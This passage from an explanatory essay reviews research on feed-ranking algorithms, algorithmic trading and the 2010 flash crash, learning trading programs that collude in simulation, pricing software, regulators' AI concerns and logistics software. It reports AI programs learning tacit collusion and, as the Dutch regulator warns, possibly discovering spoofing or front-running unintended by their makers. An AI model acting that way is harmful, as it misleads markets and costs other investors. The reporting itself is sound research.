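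The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people in this group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of the feed from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposite side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so the share from sources with mixed audiences rose. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

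None of this measurably changed people's politics. The two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized their views on issues were, in how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization), or in what they knew about politics. Two related experiments also found no detectable change in polarization. In one, 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). In the other, which Iyer summarises, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

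Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggest that a few months may be too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, and that people also get information elsewhere. The chronological group's friends also kept their ranked feeds, so a post that ranking had made popular could still reach the group when a friend shared it. Politics was also a small part of what people saw. By Iyer's account, links to political news made up only 3.9% of the content that American adults viewed on Facebook around that time.

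The ranked feed changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. They estimate that these sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. As a rough guide, undoing the 24% drop would reduce that gap to about 22%, although the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced a change publicly but the researchers had not discussed it much.

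The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, which means it can't settle how Facebook's everyday ranking affects people. It is still good evidence that three months on a very different feed changed few people's minds.

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of people's online activity during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This finding is about using a platform at all, so it can't isolate the effect of how the platforms rank content.

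### Switching the ranking on

Removing a ranked feed from people who are used to it may not show how it affected them when it was new. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing the ranking and introducing it. The researchers could do this without the company's help because X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed.

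The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and offered $2.50 for staying on it. About seven weeks later, they asked them about politics. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, before the study. The assignment moved some people onto the ranked feed, moved others off it, and left the rest on the feed they already used, for comparison.

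| Difference from people who stayed on the same feed, in percentage points | Moved to the ranked feed | Moved to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (about Ukraine's president) | +7.4 | −0.8 |
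| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences are statistically significant for people who moved to the ranked feed, and none are for people who left it. Among those who switched the ranking on, an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th. Partisanship and affective polarization did not measurably change in either direction.

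The positive results come from the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. For the Trump investigations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. In a group of 600 people, a difference of 5.5 points is 33 people. The group that had started on the ranked feed was three times as large, so a reversal of the same size would probably have shown up there.

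Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed, which can include accounts a user doesn't follow, showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the ranking off does not remove those posts.

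To check this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed. This evidence is weaker than the rest because only 599 participants let the researchers record their feeds at the end. If the explanation is right, it may also account for the Meta result. It would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook, and so stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed there, became less polarized.

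The two groups may also differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. People on the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and keener on hard news. Adjusting for these traits did not change the results, but a trait like a strong wish for control could lead people both to choose that feed and to react differently to the ranked one.

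The ranked feed had slightly more conservative and liberal posts than the chronological one, but far fewer from news organisations. Conservative posts rose from 15% to about 17% and liberal posts from 32% to 33%, while posts by news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. The change in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The findings come from one platform in one summer, and a feed that promoted other material might move people differently or not at all.

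### Posts that people react to and posts that they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a ranked feed holds people's attention simply by giving them what they like. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed the posts in random order, so that users could not easily tell which feed a post came from, and asked about each one.

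The ranked posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and users felt worse about the other party after reading them. Overall, users said they wanted the ranked posts very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so the posts that kept users there were not always the ones they said they wanted.

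Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by what the user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other side. It still contained about as much hostility towards the other party as before.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examined values instead of individual posts. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in the users' feeds. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed tended to promote them, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

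The values in posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow correlated at 0.30 with their own stated values, so people mostly follow accounts that fit their values. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. These correlations are weak, but a ranking that served people's stated values should not produce a negative one.

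Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Replies were only 6.8% of the 961 labelled reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post she dislikes may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those, and so on. The researchers say this account still needs a causal test. Their own data on it are sparse, with about 65 replies from a sample of 149 people.

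X did not comment for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed in a post that the ranking had once favoured replies and said it no longer did. Bier said the company knew that angry replies led people to see more of the same. In July 2026 it gave the reply prediction a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold. 404 Media quotes no data for that reduction. The study's findings and Bier's account could both be right, since the feeds that Epstein and colleagues studied were nearly two years old by then.

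### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between X's two feeds left affective polarization unchanged, but a ranking aimed at hostile posts can change it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feeds to a language model before displaying them. The model checked for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged political posts with at least four.

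After three days with unchanged feeds, the researchers spent a week pushing the flagged posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'. Each group had its own comparison group with unaltered feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 2.1 points among people shown fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points among those shown more. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to about three years of change in hostility between supporters of the two American parties.

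That comparison makes a small change sound large. The confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which is some reassurance that the effect is real. Anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the surveys afterwards showed no significant effect on emotions. About three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

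The researchers designed this ranking themselves, and one version removed nearly all of the flagged posts. The experiment therefore shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't measure how much X's usual order does so. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who already had some politics in their feeds, so they may have been easier to affect than people who use X mainly to follow sports.

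Moving the hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A larger study might find an effect, but Piccardi and colleagues expect it to be small. If so, a company could show fewer such posts without losing much engagement.

### No neutral order

Each of these experiments compared the effects of two ways of ordering posts. Some post has to come first, so nobody can compare a ranked feed with one that has no order. Chronological order favours accounts that post often and people who post when their followers are awake, though its simplicity makes it seem neutral.

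A user's chronological feed on X depends partly on past rankings, because people tend to follow accounts that have appeared in their feeds. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison of the chronological and ranked feeds. Such a comparison could therefore understate the effect ranking has had on someone who has used X for ten years.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Facebook's ranking in late 2020 showed users less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. Its everyday ranking would presumably show them more than a feed that kept the emergency changes permanently.

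One alternative is to compare a feed with what its users say they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people set the importance of different values and re-ranked their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new ranking put any two posts in the same order as X's about 53% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance.

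People's wishes are not a fixed standard either, because what they actually want can differ from what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives the example of a reader who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. The results suggest that she is more likely to read the sensational piece if a system recommends it, and will enjoy it more, but will feel that her time was less well spent and be less willing to pay for the service. A company citing her clicks and a critic citing her regrets could therefore disagree about whether the system gave her what she wanted.

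Preferences about feeds show the same split. In a 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Yet three quarters of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited had been using the algorithmic feed when a chronological one was available. They may have liked it, or they may never have changed the default.

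A recommender can be said to shape a choice if the person would have chosen differently under another order that the platform could have used. Anyone claiming such influence should specify that other order. By this standard every feed, even a chronological one, shapes some choices, so the claim that a platform influences people is almost always true. The claim is more informative when a ranking differs in the same way from several reasonable alternatives. Twitter's feed in 2023, for example, contained more hostile posts than both the chronological feed and one built from users' stated wishes.

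### Changing what people post

Ranking may also affect people who never see a ranked feed, because it changes what other people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people learn from this which kinds of post spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone.

Suppose a city councillor posts about bus timetables and gets five replies, then attacks an opponent and gets two hundred. After a few months, most of her posts are attacks. Her followers see them whether their feeds are ranked or chronological. An experiment comparing these two groups of followers will show little difference between them, even if ranking has made both groups angrier than they would have been without it.

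This would explain why experiments on individual users could find small effects even if ranking had a larger effect on public debate, but it does not show that ranking has had that larger effect. Clementson's article is a commentary, and the councillor might have turned to attacks anyway, since politicians did so long before feeds existed. Researchers could test the idea by changing the ranking for whole communities and comparing what people in them post. They would need a platform's cooperation and communities whose members mostly read one another.

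### Influence and intention

Something can influence people without being intelligent or intending to. The order of names on a ballot paper can win a candidate a few votes, even if the order is only alphabetical. The experiments on feeds measure how changing the order affects people, but they don't test whether the software is trying to change anyone's opinions.

X's formula counted angry and friendly replies alike, which shows how such influence can arise by accident. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says that platforms misread all engagement as a desire for more of the same. Software can amplify anger in this way without representing it or having it as a goal.

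The conservative shift on X could also have several causes. The owner's preferences might contribute, as Gauthier and colleagues recognise, and so might the posts that X's most active users react to. Elon Musk's takeover can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company.

There is better evidence that recommenders have engagement as a goal than that they have changing political views as one. People who moved to X's ranked feed became more engaged, and people who left Meta's ranked feeds spent less time on the platforms. These results support the argument by Cristianini and colleagues that a recommender is goal-driven, although they compare ranked feeds with chronological order, not with chance. The change in political views looks like a side effect under the feedback test from cybernetics, because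 no experiment has found a feed that detected its users' opinions drifting back and adjusted to move them again.

A feed could still have learned to change people in order to get more clicks later, as recommenders have done in simulations. To detect this, researchers would have to look for recommendations that reduce clicks today and increase them next month. Outsiders can rarely do that. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that audits of X's feed have analysed its outputs but not its internal components.

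Any intention is easier to find among the company's staff than in the recommender system. An engineer who first gives replies a large weight may not foresee that this will spread angry posts. Once the company knows about this effect, as Bier says X did, keeping the weight is a deliberate choice by someone at the company.

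## What automated trading and pricing show

Outsiders can rarely examine how a social media feed works, but exchanges record every trade, and regulators can identify the account behind each one. Economists have used these records to reconstruct a market crash second by second. They have also built simulated markets where they can inspect everything a trading program has learned. This work helps show how much intelligence striking results require.

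### How much trading is automated

Under European Union law, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A program that only alerts a trader, who then places the order by hand, doesn't count. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading and requires very quick connections, for instance from a computer next to the exchange's own, and a high rate of messages. The legal minimum is an average of two messages a second for a single security, or four a second for all securities on a trading venue. A program that sells a pension fund's shares over a day is algorithmic but probably not high-frequency.

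The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, collected figures from 52 trading venues for 2018 and 2019. According to its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), high-frequency trading made up about 60% of the volume in shares, and slower algorithms added to that. Bonds had almost no algorithmic trading until mid-2019, when slower algorithms jumped to a peak of around 80%. In derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), about 70% of trades were still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.

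The United States has no legal definition of high-frequency trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that it makes up roughly 55% of US share trading and about 40% of Europe's. ESMA's *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014), which covered 100 stocks in May 2013, put the share at either 24% or 43% of the value traded, depending on the method. A count of specialist firms, for example, would leave out a bank that trades just as fast. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called algorithmic trading as a whole "pervasive", according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*.

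None of these figures measures intelligence, because a program that sells the same number of shares every minute counts as algorithmic, and so does one that has learned from millions of past trades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices had fallen more than 4%. They then dropped another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces the sequence to one large sale of E-mini futures. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each was worth about $55,000 that day.

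At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that set the rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or deadline.

High-frequency traders and other buyers bought the first contracts. Some of these buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-frequency traders seldom hold a contract for long, so they soon began to sell too, largely to one another. The joint report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, calls this a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts,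 about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

This trading could speed up the original sale because of the 9% rule. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 1,800. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared.

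By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By then the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

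Some shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price.

The role of the original sale is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that all of the program's orders waited for buyers to accept its price. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half were orders to sell at whatever price was available.

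### Intelligence or interacting rules

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. Among the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings, it classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts did about 34% of the trading on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

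Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. But the statistical relationship between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. That relationship did change for slower traders who did similar business.

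The programs' makers had probably not planned for such a crash, so it was a fair test of intelligence. The selling program did badly because it kept selling when there were hardly any buyers, which tends to lower the price a seller gets. The fast traders' programs may have served their owners well, since a firm with small holdings loses less in a fall, but they did so by sticking to their usual pattern. Their usual advantage was speed. On the ordinary days, prices tended to rise in the second after they bought, which fits the theory that they reacted to news slightly sooner than others and bought at out-of-date prices.

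Interacting rules are therefore enough to explain the crash. Each rule was reasonable, or at least understandable, but together they produced a result that their owners had no evident reason to want. Another simple rule, the automatic pause, helped to end the crash. However, Kirilenko and colleagues had only records of completed trades, not the programs' code or the orders that never went through, so they could not have distinguished a simple program from a sophisticated one that kept to its usual pattern.

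The crash is also an unusual case. According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of how well share markets work in normal conditions, but some types may worsen periods of stress.

### A market of learning programs

Traditional trading programs follow rules that people have written. Programs trained by reinforcement learning work out their own, and the SEC has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses this method. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to see what happens when several such programs trade with one another. In each round, a new security comes up for sale and pays out its true value at the end. There are four kinds of participant:

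- Speculators, of whom there are at least two, know the true value in advance.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value.
- "Information-insensitive" investors ignore news about the value. They buy when the price is below the security's long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker, who cannot tell the speculators' orders from the noise traders', sets the price. It tries to keep the price accurate without having to hold too many securities itself.

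Speculators reveal their information by trading on it. If they buy heavily, the price rises towards the true value and they earn less on each unit. In a simplified example with invented figures, a security usually worth $100 will pay $220 this time. Two speculators, A and B, know this, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
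| Both hold back | 30 | 30 | $160 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only B holds back | 45 | 30 | $175 | $2,025 | $1,350 |
| Both compete | 40 | 40 | $180 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Both do best overall if they hold back, but each would gain by buying more while the other held back. In ordinary competition, they end up in the bottom row. Competition also makes the price more accurate, since $180 is closer to the true value than $160.

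Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from some of the simulated recommenders. Each program has a table with an estimated value for every possible order in every situation. The situation consists of the security's present value, together with the previous round's value and price. After each round, the program updates the entry for the order it has just placed:

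new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α (alpha) is the forgetting rate, which determines how much the latest result counts relative to earlier ones, and ρ (rho) is the weight on the future. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks an order at random to try out alternatives, but less often as training goes on.

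The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of how the market worked. In a wide range of simulated markets, they still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. This hurt other investors, because prices became less accurate and it became harder to trade without moving them. The programs learned to do this in two different ways.

### Punishing a rival who trades too much

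The first route appeared in markets with little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors. A program had no access to its rivals' orders, but an unusual price indicated that one of them had traded too much. The programs learned to trade cautiously while prices stayed near the expected level and aggressively after prices moved far from it. Everyone's profits then fell for a time.

In the example, A gains $225 if it stops holding back for one round. Each later round of full competition costs A $200 compared with holding back, so two such rounds are enough to make the move unprofitable if A values future profits nearly as much as present ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and described it in the 1980s as a way for firms to maintain a cartel without watching one another directly.

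This route fails in markets with a lot of noise trading. A strange price there may come from random orders, so nobody can tell whether a rival has stopped cooperating.

### Giving up on good strategies too early

In those noisier markets, the programs avoided aggressive trading because they underestimated its profits. They had not learned to punish anyone.

For example, suppose a large order earns an average of $10 and a small one earns a steady $8. (These figures are also invented, and they ignore future profits.) The large order's profit varies a lot because random price movements affect every unit in it. The program has correctly estimated a large order's value at $10, but then it loses $20 on one in an unlucky round. With a forgetting rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = $7. That is below $8, so the program switches to small orders. It then places almost no large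 orders, so the mistaken estimate stays at $7.

Good luck does not cause a lasting error. After a profit of $40, the estimate would rise to $13, but the program would keep placing large orders, and ordinary results would bring the estimate back towards $10. Only bad luck makes a program stop collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. A lower forgetting rate helps because the estimate changes less after each result. At a rate of 0.01, the same $20 loss would reduce the estimate only to $9.70, and the program would keep placing large orders.

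When all the speculators make this mistake, they all hold back and earn more. Dou and colleagues call the first route collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In the second case, programs that forgot faster, and therefore learned less well, earned higher profits as a group.

The researchers also let the programs choose how advanced their learning would be. The programs often settled on less advanced versions, although any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone.

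### What the profits do not reveal

The speculators can earn profits above the competitive level either by learning a strategy or by accident, because they have all learned badly. An observer who saw only the profits could not tell which had happened. This is a problem for anyone who infers intelligence from results, as Cristianini and colleagues do.

Less noise trading strengthens collusion that depends on punishment, because prices become easier to interpret, but weakens collusion that depends on bad learning. Giving future profits more weight in the programs' decisions also strengthens the first kind but has little effect on the second. The feedback test from cybernetics also distinguishes the two. Programs that punish respond when a rival deviates, which helps sustain the collusion, while programs that have merely stopped placing large orders have no such response.

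Even the more strategic programs are narrow, since they receive three numbers and choose the size of an order. Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and real trading programs may use other methods. All the speculators in each simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. The researchers think real firms may become alike in this way if they build on similar AI models.

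In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the finance writer Aaron Brown objects to the paper's use of the word "collusion", which he counts, with its variants, 322 times in 44 pages. He writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent.

He is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion", and the word fits especially badly when programs hold back because of a learning error. But Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour: traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and if each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. Using another name for this would matter in a court deciding whether anyone had broken the law, but it would not make prices any more accurate for other investors.

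### Petrol prices in Germany

Economists had found similar behaviour in simulations of shops and manufacturers before anyone simulated traders. Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because companies seldom say what pricing software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

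Stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that was only better at predicting demand should also have helped stations with no competitors.

Dou and colleagues cite this research as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. The research does not show how the algorithms produced higher prices. They may have learned to punish rivals' price cuts, they may have stopped trying price cuts of their own too soon, or their makers may have programmed them to respond cautiously to rivals. Drivers pay more in all three cases, but only the first would be evidence of a learned strategy.

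### What the Dutch regulator found

*AI in Capital Markets*, an exploratory report published by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) in April 2026, cites the regulator's 2023 finding that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. But it says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and that human approvals and rules still usually apply. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) found that asset managers use AI mainly to gather information and analyse data, though the AFM expects them to use it more in trading strategies.

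The AFM is mainly concerned that self-learning programs may discover forms of misconduct that nobody intended. One example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders to give a false impression of demand. A program with an order to sell might find that placing buy orders first raises the price, and learn to do this without assessing whether it misleads people. A program might also learn to recognise a pension fund's large purchase from the pattern of small orders and buy first, making the fund pay more. The AFM warns that adding rules against such behaviour to a program's objective may not remove it entirely, and that later training can weaken the rules. It presents spoofing as an illustration of what could happen, so the report is better evidence of a plausible risk than of how often programs already do this.

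The AFM also worries that programs using similar models and data will react in the same way. Its example is from April 2025, when an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, and it fell back before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM treats this as a case of trading programs amplifying one another. But people read the post too, so the size of the swing alone does not show how much of it software caused.

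The AFM holds firms fully responsible for what their programs do, however complex the technology. It wants them to record each retraining and each change to a program's objective, and to test how models behave when others react the same way. It has also told firms to focus on AI in this year's required self-assessments, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

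European supervisors describe trading software in terms close to those that Cristianini and colleagues use for agents. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a trading strategy is a set of decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". This definition covers both the program that sold 75,000 futures at 9% of volume and one that has learned to punish its rivals, and neither has to do anything except trade to meet it.

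## What logistics and scheduling software decides

Logistics software mostly affects people through their jobs. It sets the order of a driver's stops, moves a warehouse worker to another station or gives a shop assistant the Saturday shift, and the employer expects them to comply. Some companies record how often workers depart from these instructions, which is a fairly direct measure of how much the software decides.

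### The order of the stops

The parcel company UPS plans its delivery rounds with a program called ORION. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), who work for the company, describe the program in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. They expected all 55,000 of UPS's American drivers to be using it by the end of 2016. A typical driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day.

Nobody can compare that many routes by hand. Even ten stops can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and checking one a second, day and night, would take a driver six weeks. A computer can check them all in seconds. For 140 stops the number of orders has 242 digits, too many for any computer to check, so ORION computes a good route that may not be the best.

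An invented example with three stops shows what such a program compares. A van is at a junction on a long straight road. Stop A is 2 minutes' drive to the east and stop B is 4 minutes to the west. Stop C is a shop 10 minutes to the east that expects its parcel within 12 minutes. The cost of a route is the minutes of driving plus a penalty for each minute of lateness at the shop. Ignoring the time spent at each door, three of the six possible orders come out like this:

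| Order | Minutes of driving | Minutes late at C | Cost with a penalty of 0.5 | Cost with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 22 | 10 | 27 | 42 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

A driver who always went to the nearest stop would follow the first row, which is worse than the second at any penalty. The choice between the second and third rows depends on the penalty. If it is below 1, the shop waits, and if it is above 1, the van arrives on time. Someone at the company sets the penalty, much as X's staff set the weight on a reply. The program cannot take into account whether the shop needs the parcel, or whether a phone call could extend the deadline by ten minutes.

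ORION's total includes the cost of driving, waiting and lateness, plus a penalty for moving customers too far from their usual place in the round. Delivery deadlines and the limits on a customer's place in the round are "soft" constraints, which a route can break if it takes a penalty. Other constraints are strict, and some groups of stops must come in a fixed order. Engineers raised the penalty for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both cause accidents. Planners at each depot can adjust the limits on a customer's place in the round and choose how much spare time to leave before a deadline. They also decide which parcels go in which van.

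UPS added the penalty for unfamiliar routes after its testers concluded that drivers could not use the routes from an early version of the program, which on paper minimized cost and met the delivery deadlines. The routes changed from day to day, so parcels were no longer on the shelves in the order of delivery. The program also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were due back there anyway to collect parcels. The company had few written rules about what made a route good, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. The program could not have discovered this itself, because its objective did not account for drivers having to search the van for parcels.

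When the team demonstrated the improved version in October 2007, a vice president stopped the ride halfway and asked whether UPS had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing for years, "and rewarding them for it". Holland and colleagues estimated that the software would eventually save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year. Over 250 working days, that is about seven miles a day for each driver. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis, one of the developers, estimates that cutting one mile per driver per day saves $50 million a year. At that rate, seven miles would save $350 million, which agrees with the first estimate, though both estimates come from UPS.

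Drivers may depart from the planned order. *Meet ORION* (2014), a guide by TDU, a reform group in the drivers' union, says UPS wanted drivers to follow the planned order 85% of the time and called in those who fell short. If UPS measures this by stops, a driver with 150 stops could make about 22 of them out of order. The 85% figure is a target reported by opponents of the system, not a record of what drivers did. The guide also mentions early instructions to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. It advises drivers who get a senseless instruction to raise the problem with management, "then work as directed" and write it down.

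Holland and colleagues concede that some drivers can do better than ORION, which misses things that a person would easily notice. Levis told Esri, a mapping software company, that deploying ORION took about twice the effort of building it, because "you've got to make 50,000 drivers use it."

### Robots and staff at Amazon

In Amazon's warehouses, hundreds of thousands of robots carry packages to the right chute or bring shelves to workstations, where people add or remove items. A central coordinator assigns the tasks, and the floor plan determines which moves are allowed. A robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Employees rarely override these moves, because the robots make whatever move they are given and no employee could review them all.

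*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four models trained on records of these movements to forecast what the fleet will do. In the paper they do not direct the robots, though people sometimes assume they do. The researchers hope to adapt them later, as developers adapt other foundation models, to anticipate congestion, reroute robots and reschedule work.

The researchers tested the models by having them predict the next 60 seconds of movement on seven warehouse floors kept out of the training data. The best model's predicted positions were off by an average of 8.7 metres. Its estimate of the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in one another's way was off by 3.4%, so if the true share were 20%, the estimate would be about 19.3% or 20.7%. A model about nine times as large, which treated the floor as an image, was off by 25 metres on position and 187% on lost time. The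 results are promising for planning, but predicting congestion does not by itself determine which robot should give way.

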